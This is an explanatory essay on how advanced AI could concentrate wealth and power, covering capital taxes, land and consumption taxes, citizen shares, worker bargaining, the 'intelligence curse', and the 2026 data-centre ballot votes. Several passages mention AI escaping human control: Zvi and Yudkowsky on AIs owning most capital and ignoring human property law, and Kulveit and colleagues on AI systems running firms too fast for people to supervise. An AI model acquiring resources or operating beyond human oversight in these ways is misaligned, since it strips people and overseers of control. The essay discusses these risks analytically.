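Rich families have rarely kept their fortunes growing for long. Heirs spend the money, founders give it away, and many fortunes are not invested in the industries that grow fastest. Trammell and Patel expect these limits to weaken if people live much longer, or if trusts and AI managers can prevent heirs from spending their inheritance.

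The tastes of the largest savers would then strongly influence prices. Suppose savers spend 2% of their income on human services and everyone else spends 20%. If each group receives half of all income, 11% of all income goes to human services. If savers receive 87%, as in the example of the two families, the share falls to about 4%. Tutors would earn less relative to landowners if the people with most of the money wanted data centre sites more than lessons.

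Imas told Patel that people often pursue wealth to be admired, and that rich people have historically ended up spending their wealth. If returns fell, they would also have less reason to keep saving. Trammell replied that a few people who always want more could still come to dominate, because their wealth would grow fastest.

How fast savers get richer also depends on what they want to buy. If one robot can become 100 robots in a year, its owner earns a return of 9,900% measured in robots. But if the price of a robot in terms of beachfront land falls by 99% that year, the owner can't buy any more beachfront than before.

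#### The main replies

The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share might rise to 70% or 80% but is unlikely to reach 100%. For capital to keep growing without limit, its return must cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine must earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist. But hardware becomes obsolete partly because its replacement is better and cheaper, so each dollar saved buys more computing power. The 33% may therefore overstate how much obsolescence slows accumulation. Even if capital's share stopped at 80%, most income would go to the owners of capital.

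Inequality could also increase long before machines can do everything. In a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), automation increases it by raising the return on wealth, and wages at the bottom can stagnate.

Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, questions whether people would still own the capital. If AIs can own property and invest better than people, they would end up with most of it. Zvi also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees no reason for a superintelligent AI to respect human property law. If human ownership survived, Zvi would care less about inequality than about whether everyone had enough, and a very small tax could pay for that in such a rich economy.

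### What different taxes would do

Taxes differ in how they affect the prices of scarce inputs and people's reasons to save. The table compares taxes with ways of distributing the proceeds:

| Policy | Effect on prices | Effect on incentives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land-value tax | plots become cheaper to buy; rents stay about the same | none on the amount of land |
| Consumption tax | purchases cost more | little effect on saving |
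| Capital tax | machines cost firms more to rent | less saving, or more investment abroad |
| Cash payments | rents can rise where housing is limited | people may choose to work less |
| Shares for every citizen | dividends affect prices much as cash does | depends mostly on the tax that pays for them |
| Direct provision | rents fall if it adds housing | recipients have less choice |

Suppose a plot of land earns $10,000 a year in rent and sells for $200,000. A permanent tax of half the rent would cut the plot's price to about $100,000, and whoever owns the land when the tax is announced would bear that loss. The tenant would pay the same rent as before, because the tax changes neither the number of plots nor the demand for them.

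A land tax cannot raise more than land earns. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income, not counting the value of urban locations. In the United States, 5% of output is nearly $5,000 per person a year. If automation raised output tenfold, the same share would be nearly $50,000, which could support everyone comfortably if rents did not rise too much. But the other 95% of income could still go to a few owners of machines.

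A flat consumption tax, with the proceeds paid out equally, does not discourage saving as long as people expect the rate to stay the same. Tom Holden, whom Zvi cites, prefers it to a capital tax because he cares about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth. But a billionaire who reinvests 99% of a year's income pays tax on only 1% of it that year, so wealth can keep getting more concentrated.

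Trammell and Patel therefore favour a progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide, though they concede that it would slow growth once growth depends on reinvesting capital. Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers may bear the cost of the tax as long as wages still matter. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a third of income goes to the owners of machines, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is one. With a 50% tax on returns, machines must earn 10% before tax. Investors let the stock of machines shrink until they do, and wages fall by 29%. The tax raises revenue equal to 12% of the original output, but workers lose wages equal to almost 20% of it, so they are worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

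This calculation leaves out depreciation and describes the very long run. Workers would do better if savers accepted lower returns. In the first years, the tax would fall mainly on machine owners, because most machines would already exist.

High returns would also make it easier to avoid a national tax. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who responds to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. They estimate that the untaxed country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after around a decade if the return is 5%, but after no more than a year if the return is 100%.

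They see inheritance taxes as a less harmful way to tax capital. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. Zvi objects that an inheritance tax would raise little if medical progress stopped rich people from dying.

### Cash, shares and housing

Suppose a town has 100 flats and can't build more. Each of its 100 households has $3,000 a month and spends a third of it on rent. If the government gives every household another $600 a month, using money raised elsewhere, they all try to rent better or larger flats. Rents rise from $1,000 to $1,200, so landlords receive a third of the money and nobody has more space. Households can still spend the other $400 on food, clothes and software, because producers can make more of these. A tax on the higher land rents could recover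 the landlords' gain.

Song shows that transferring money between people raises the price of a scarce good only if the recipients would spend a larger share of an extra dollar on it than the payers would. If the recipients spend 35 cents of each dollar on housing and the payers would have spent 15, each dollar transferred adds 20 cents to housing demand. If both would spend 25 cents, the transfer leaves rents unchanged.

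Building housing provides space more directly. If households keep spending a third of their income on housing, 10% more of it would lower the rent for the same space from $1,000 to about $910. If a government instead rented existing flats for poor families, it would leave fewer for everyone else and push up their rents.

Song finds that, for automated goods, cash is at least as good for the recipient as direct provision of equal cost. Someone who gets 100 hours of chip time and isn't allowed to resell it might have preferred to spend the money on dental treatment. But if the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of compute, direct provision is the cheapest way, because some people would spend cash on other things. During a shortage, free compute for some users leaves less for others.

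Shares would give people an income from capital without requiring them to save. If a government bought 10% of all public stock from existing owners in proportion to their holdings, and divided it equally, the poorest half would own 5.9% of public stock instead of 1%. The government would have to decide which companies to include, and Imas told Patel that this approach could fail badly if the profits went to companies outside the portfolio. Recipients might also sell their shares early and be left with nothing, so Trammell and Patel consider limits on how fast people can spend their capital.

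Shares take time to earn useful returns, so they would not help someone who lost a job six months ago. A negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings and pays them less as they earn more, could help immediately. Imas finds shares attractive partly because he worries that people who depend on government payments would be at the mercy of whoever is in power.

### Countries that own little of the AI supply chain

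A national tax can redistribute only income within that country's tax jurisdiction. If most AI profits go to shareholders in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, Nigeria's government cannot tax most of those profits. It could tax its citizens' purchases of foreign AI services, but that would make the services more expensive in Nigeria.

Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by giving underused workers better equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose this way of catching up once machines can do the work, so relative incomes would roughly depend on how much capital each country starts with. Some countries could earn more from minerals or energy. Gulf states with oil already do this by hosting data centres. But foreigners often own part of these resources, and in South Africa they own about half.

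Trammell told Patel that such countries should start investing in the world's AI supply chain now, through a national fund or by helping citizens buy shares. A country with an average income of $2,000 that invested $100 per person each year at a 5% return would have about $1,260 per person after ten years. If returns then rose to 30%, that sum would earn about $380 a year, far less than a lost wage of $2,000, though each dollar might buy many more manufactured goods. The country would earn less if share prices had already risen in expectation of the profits.

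Trammell would also teach people to use AI, in case full automation takes a long time. Patel doubts that countries with weak schools could become especially good at this. Imas is more hopeful, noting that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany. Freely available models could make it easier for countries to get ahead in this way, but running them requires chips and electricity. A country with few data centres would still pay foreign owners to use theirs, and during a shortage that price would include a scarcity rent.

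## Bargaining power and political control

Taxes, citizen shares and public housing could spread the income from scarce inputs widely, but only if somebody can make governments adopt them. Ordinary people have some power to do this because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. Automation could reduce both needs.

Bargaining power depends on what each side would lose if they stopped cooperating. Suppose a bookkeeper could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, and the employer would have to pay $45 an hour to get the books done another way. Any wage between $15 and $45 leaves both better off than parting. If they split the difference, the bookkeeper earns $30. If AI cuts the cost of the employer's alternative to $25, the same split gives $20, even though the bookkeeper works as well as before. If that cost falls below $15, no wage suits both and the job ends.

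### Strikes and resignations

Suppose a firm pays its 100 workers $20,000 a day and brings in $60,000 after materials. A strike costs the workers $20,000 a day and the firm the $40,000 it would have kept. If AI could do 70% of the work for $6,000 a day, and the firm's income fell only in proportion to the missing work, the firm would take in $42,000 a day during a strike and keep $36,000. The strike would then cost the firm only $4,000 a day, while the workers would still lose $20,000. The firm earns more with its workers than with AI alone, so it may never install the AI, but having that option still weakens the union.

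The result changes if the other 30% of the work includes a weak link. If nothing can leave the factory without an inspection that only people can do, AI can't keep the firm running during a strike. The strike again costs the firm the full $40,000 a day, and a few inspectors could stop the whole factory by themselves.

Resigning can also become less effective. Drago and Laine (2025) note in *The Intelligence Curse* that technology companies offer free gourmet meals and laundry because their employees could leave for a competitor. But if an AI can do a star researcher's work, a company can run as many copies as it can afford chips for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers. People who refused to work in those industries would then do less to hold them back. These arguments are based on incentives,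 and there is little experience yet of employers replacing strikers with AI.

Workers at physical bottlenecks may gain leverage for a time. Suppose 200 electricians are finishing a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. At the October rent, and with electricity at the household price, each chip would earn about $2.50 an hour after power costs. Each day of delay holds up $6 million of income, or $30,000 per electrician. The owner gets some of that money later, but the chips lose value in the meantime. The electricians can use this leverage only if the owner can't bring in others. High pay will attract trainees, and robots that can wire a building would end the electricians' leverage.

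### Why a government might need its citizens less

Governments have also depended on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even collecting taxes relies on most people complying voluntarily.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a child, who later pays $300,000 more in tax as a result. If AI takes over the work, the schooling costs as much as before but brings in nothing. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse. They expect governments to live increasingly on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and suggest watching the sources of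 state revenue for signs of this. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

The argument applies less well to revenue from land. Much of a city plot's value comes from people wanting to live near each other, so a government that taxed land would still gain from making its cities pleasant. That incentive would weaken if data centres and solar farms became the main bidders for land.

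### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil and minerals. Countries rich in these resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil wells has little financial reason to develop its people's skills. But the countries they describe have fared very differently:

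| Country | Income from resources | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | about 30% of state revenue | a national fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | about a third of state revenue | 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Oman | slightly over $8,000 per person | child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | about the same as Oman | infant deaths per 1,000 births fell only from 263 to 109 |

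Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, so that share alone is a poor warning sign. But Congo's government also has far less money per person, so Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. They had similar resource income per person, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, found that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states.

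Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service, working courts and active media when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's established democracies, which would enter an AI boom in a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

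However, Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has ever been able to do entirely without its people's work. Drago and Laine therefore expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, since AI could also replace soldiers and officials and, unlike oil, will not run out. They doubt countries could still follow Oman's path, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

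In other ways AI is a weaker source of rent than oil. An oil field keeps its value for years without much innovation, while an AI company has to keep improving its models to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition pushes AI prices down to cost, most of the benefit goes to users, and the government has to find its revenue elsewhere. Political influence also depends on more than paying tax. Pensioners in rich democracies often receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote.

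Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, disputes a different part of the theory, the claim that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. He argues that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support it. This does little to settle the political question, because a country can keep its factories and still have a government that neglects its people.

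### When households do little of the spending

People also influence production by buying things. If many families want flats, rents rise and developers build more, whether or not they care about the families. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so prices mostly reflect what households want and can pay for.

Suppose households do 70% of all spending, and companies run by AI do the other 30%, buying chips, land and power for their own expansion. If household spending grows by 3% a year and the companies' spending by 20%, the household share falls to 34% after ten years and 10% after twenty, though by then households spend 81% more than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, where people are richer than before but producers mostly serve other customers.

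For land, households' relative decline becomes an absolute one. If everyone spends a fixed fraction of their budget on land, its price rises in line with total spending, almost 13-fold in twenty years. Households can then afford only a seventh as much land as before, despite their higher incomes. Kulveit and colleagues use "absolute disempowerment" to describe a rich economy where people struggle to meet basic needs. They add that suppliers might stop maintaining infrastructure that only people use, even while entertainment and other products of cheap cognitive labor remained abundant.

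In the example, the companies' spending has nothing to do with what people want. Real companies have owners, though, and a company that builds a data centre today expects somebody to pay for what it produces. If most people owned shares and the companies paid out their profits, household spending would grow with the companies. Production would serve most people's needs less if a few owners kept reinvesting the profits, or if owners lost control of the AI systems running the companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of control is a real danger, because AI would work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise, and firms that insisted on close supervision would lose to firms that didn't.

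Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that the paper's feedback loops only make the problem worse, whereas people who lose influence can organise and governments can change course. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would also put pressure on the institutions that might resist.

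Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, which he doesn't expect to be peaceful. He thinks anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The effect of resistance depends partly on whether people can withhold something that AI companies need.

### Who can refuse land, power and chips

AI companies need physical inputs, and several groups can withhold them:

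| Input | Who can refuse | Where else a buyer can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites and building permits | landowners, local and state governments, courts | many other towns, states and countries |
| Grid connections | utilities and their regulators | other regions, or a private power station |
| Advanced chips | a few manufacturers and their governments | very few places |

Bargaining power depends largely on how hard each party is to replace, as shown in the last column. Taiwan's chip plants, South Korea's memory makers and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, would be very hard to replace. A single town that could host a data centre is much easier to replace. Suppose a developer plans to spend $12 billion on a data centre, and building at the next-best site would cost 3% more. If the town refuses, the developer pays an extra $360 million, so the town cannot win concessions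 worth more than that.

A refusal can also cost the town a lot. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) reports a state official's estimate that Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, would bring $1.3 billion in pay for construction workers and almost $1 billion in taxes within five years. Some places refuse anyway. Kertscher's *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (2026) reports that DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down the project even though the developer had promised the community broader investments and protections than any other developer had.

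Controlling something everybody needs doesn't always bring political power. Imas told Patel that an electricity monopoly such as Con Edison has little political influence because its users get most of the benefit of the electricity. Price regulation is probably another reason. Companies that own computing capacity might also have less influence if they had to serve every customer on regulated terms.

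### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall opposed development. Citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on doors.

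By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026 and favoured tighter control in 46, according to figures from the election website Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey in which about three in four voters opposed a new data centre in their community, including majorities in both Republican and Democratic states.

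The votes show that people can use political rights to control land, even against much richer opponents, without owning the sites or threatening a strike. This is evidence against the view that political power depends only on economic power. But most of these voters still work and pay taxes, so we can't infer from the votes how responsive governments would be to people they no longer needed.

The votes also have practical limits:

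- The measures passed in small and rural communities, as Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* points out. They do not bind the next county.
- Only 23 states allow citizens to put measures on the ballot, according to MultiState, a government-relations firm. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause on data centres.
- Courts can intervene. Construction Owners' *Wisconsin vote targets data centers* reports that a court could overturn a measure approved earlier in Port Washington, which requires voters' consent for tax incentives.
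- Voters decided what could be built near them. They had no say over what AI companies use their computers for or who receives the profits.

Developers can move data centre projects elsewhere. Kump argues that data centres are going to places where people cannot refuse them. If so, local votes against data centres shift the noise and power lines to communities with less political influence without reducing the total amount of compute. Wider restrictions would be harder to avoid. In July, New York's governor paused permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). If enough places refuse, the remaining permitted sites earn a larger scarcity rent and compute becomes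 more expensive.

Local opposition to data centers can also free land for housing. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that Amazon dropped plans for four facilities in Northern Virginia and that the site will instead be used for homes and other development.

### Owning an asset is not the same as controlling it

The Digital Gateway, a proposed data-centre complex in Virginia, shows how little control landowners may have over the use of their land. According to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), landowners who wanted to sell to developers approached county officials in late 2020. The county approved the rezonings in December 2023. Opponents objected to large buildings beside a national battlefield. The Virginia Court of Appeals voided the rezonings in a dispute over whether the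 county had given proper public notice, and one of the developers, QTS, ended the project in July 2026. The landowners kept their land but could not sell it for the use that would have paid most.

Owning an asset, receiving its income and deciding its use can belong to different people:

| Asset | Owner | Who receives the income | Who decides its use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Virginia land | local landowners | the same landowners | the county, subject to the courts |
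| A saver's Meta share | the saver | the saver, when Meta pays dividends | mostly Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder |
| A rented AI chip | a cloud company | the cloud company | the customer, within the company's terms |
| Norway's oil fund | the state | the public, through government spending | elected politicians |

Giving every citizen shares would spread income but not necessarily control. Patel observed that Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits but prefers that it build more data centres. Small shareholders cannot overrule that choice, though they can sell their shares.

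Governments can also direct assets they don't own. Patel mentioned a threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This American law gives the government powers over private production. He worries that governments could pressure a few leading AI companies this way more easily than many equal ones.

### Relying on the state for an income

Today most people can earn a living whether or not they support the government. Imas worries that people who depend on government payments would lose this independence. He told Patel that relying on officials for basic needs would be "really dangerous". A new government could end the payments, and people would have no wages to fall back on.

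Patel asked whether any government scheme would have the same problem. Imas replied that people who received shares would own them as any other shareholder does. This is an advantage because a legislature can cut a payment in its yearly budget but would usually need a new law to take away shares, and the owners could go to court. However, a 90% tax on dividends would have almost the same effect as taking the shares.

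Governments also might not set up adequate payments in the first place. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. They also worry that a country that taxed AI companies to support its people would fall behind countries that didn't. Imas is more hopeful about emergencies. He told Patel that governments spent quickly during the COVID pandemic, and that a sudden rise of 2 or 3 percentage points in unemployment would count as a national emergency. If people instead move gradually into worse-paid jobs, as telephone operators did, the political response may be much weaker.

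### Would property rights hold?

Savings, shares and land protect people only as long as others respect their ownership. One reason to expect that others will is that rich investors and companies need secure property too. If a government seized small shareholders' assets, large investors might fear they were next and move their money abroad. Respecting small holdings would also cost little in a very rich economy.

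But a government can protect property in general and still take it from particular groups. The United States took land from Native American nations despite signing treaties with them, while enforcing the property rights of settlers. Governments can also force owners to sell land for roads and power lines. Owners usually receive the market price, which may not compensate someone who wanted to stay.

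Military technology also affects political control. Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary people, and inequality fell. If autonomous weapons replaced soldiers, governments would again need fewer people to fight for them. Leaders might also find it easier to seize power, because soldiers could no longer refuse their orders. Drago and Laine note that programmers could counter this by building limits on the weapons' use into the software. Such limits would help only if the person in charge couldn't remove them.

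These arguments suggest that property rights alone are weak protection for people who have no other power. Votes, independent courts and control over the armed forces would still matter, even if everyone owned a share of the machines.

### The pace set by institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and call for reforming institutions and making society more resilient. If they are right about the pace of AI's effects on society, people would have years to strengthen courts, election rules and ownership while employers and governments still needed their work.

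The main objection is competition. Trammell told Patel that he thinks licensing rules and the custom of trusting only humans as judges and legislators are temporary. He expects that AI-run political systems would probably outcompete the rest once they were much more efficient. This argument is more persuasive for companies, which can go bankrupt, than for countries, which can stay inefficient for a very long time. The data-centre votes partly support Kapoor and colleagues, because local institutions have already stopped projects that companies had the money and technology to build.

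If jobs and pay decline a little each year, there may be no single year bad enough to make governments act, and workers will have less leverage each time they ask them to.
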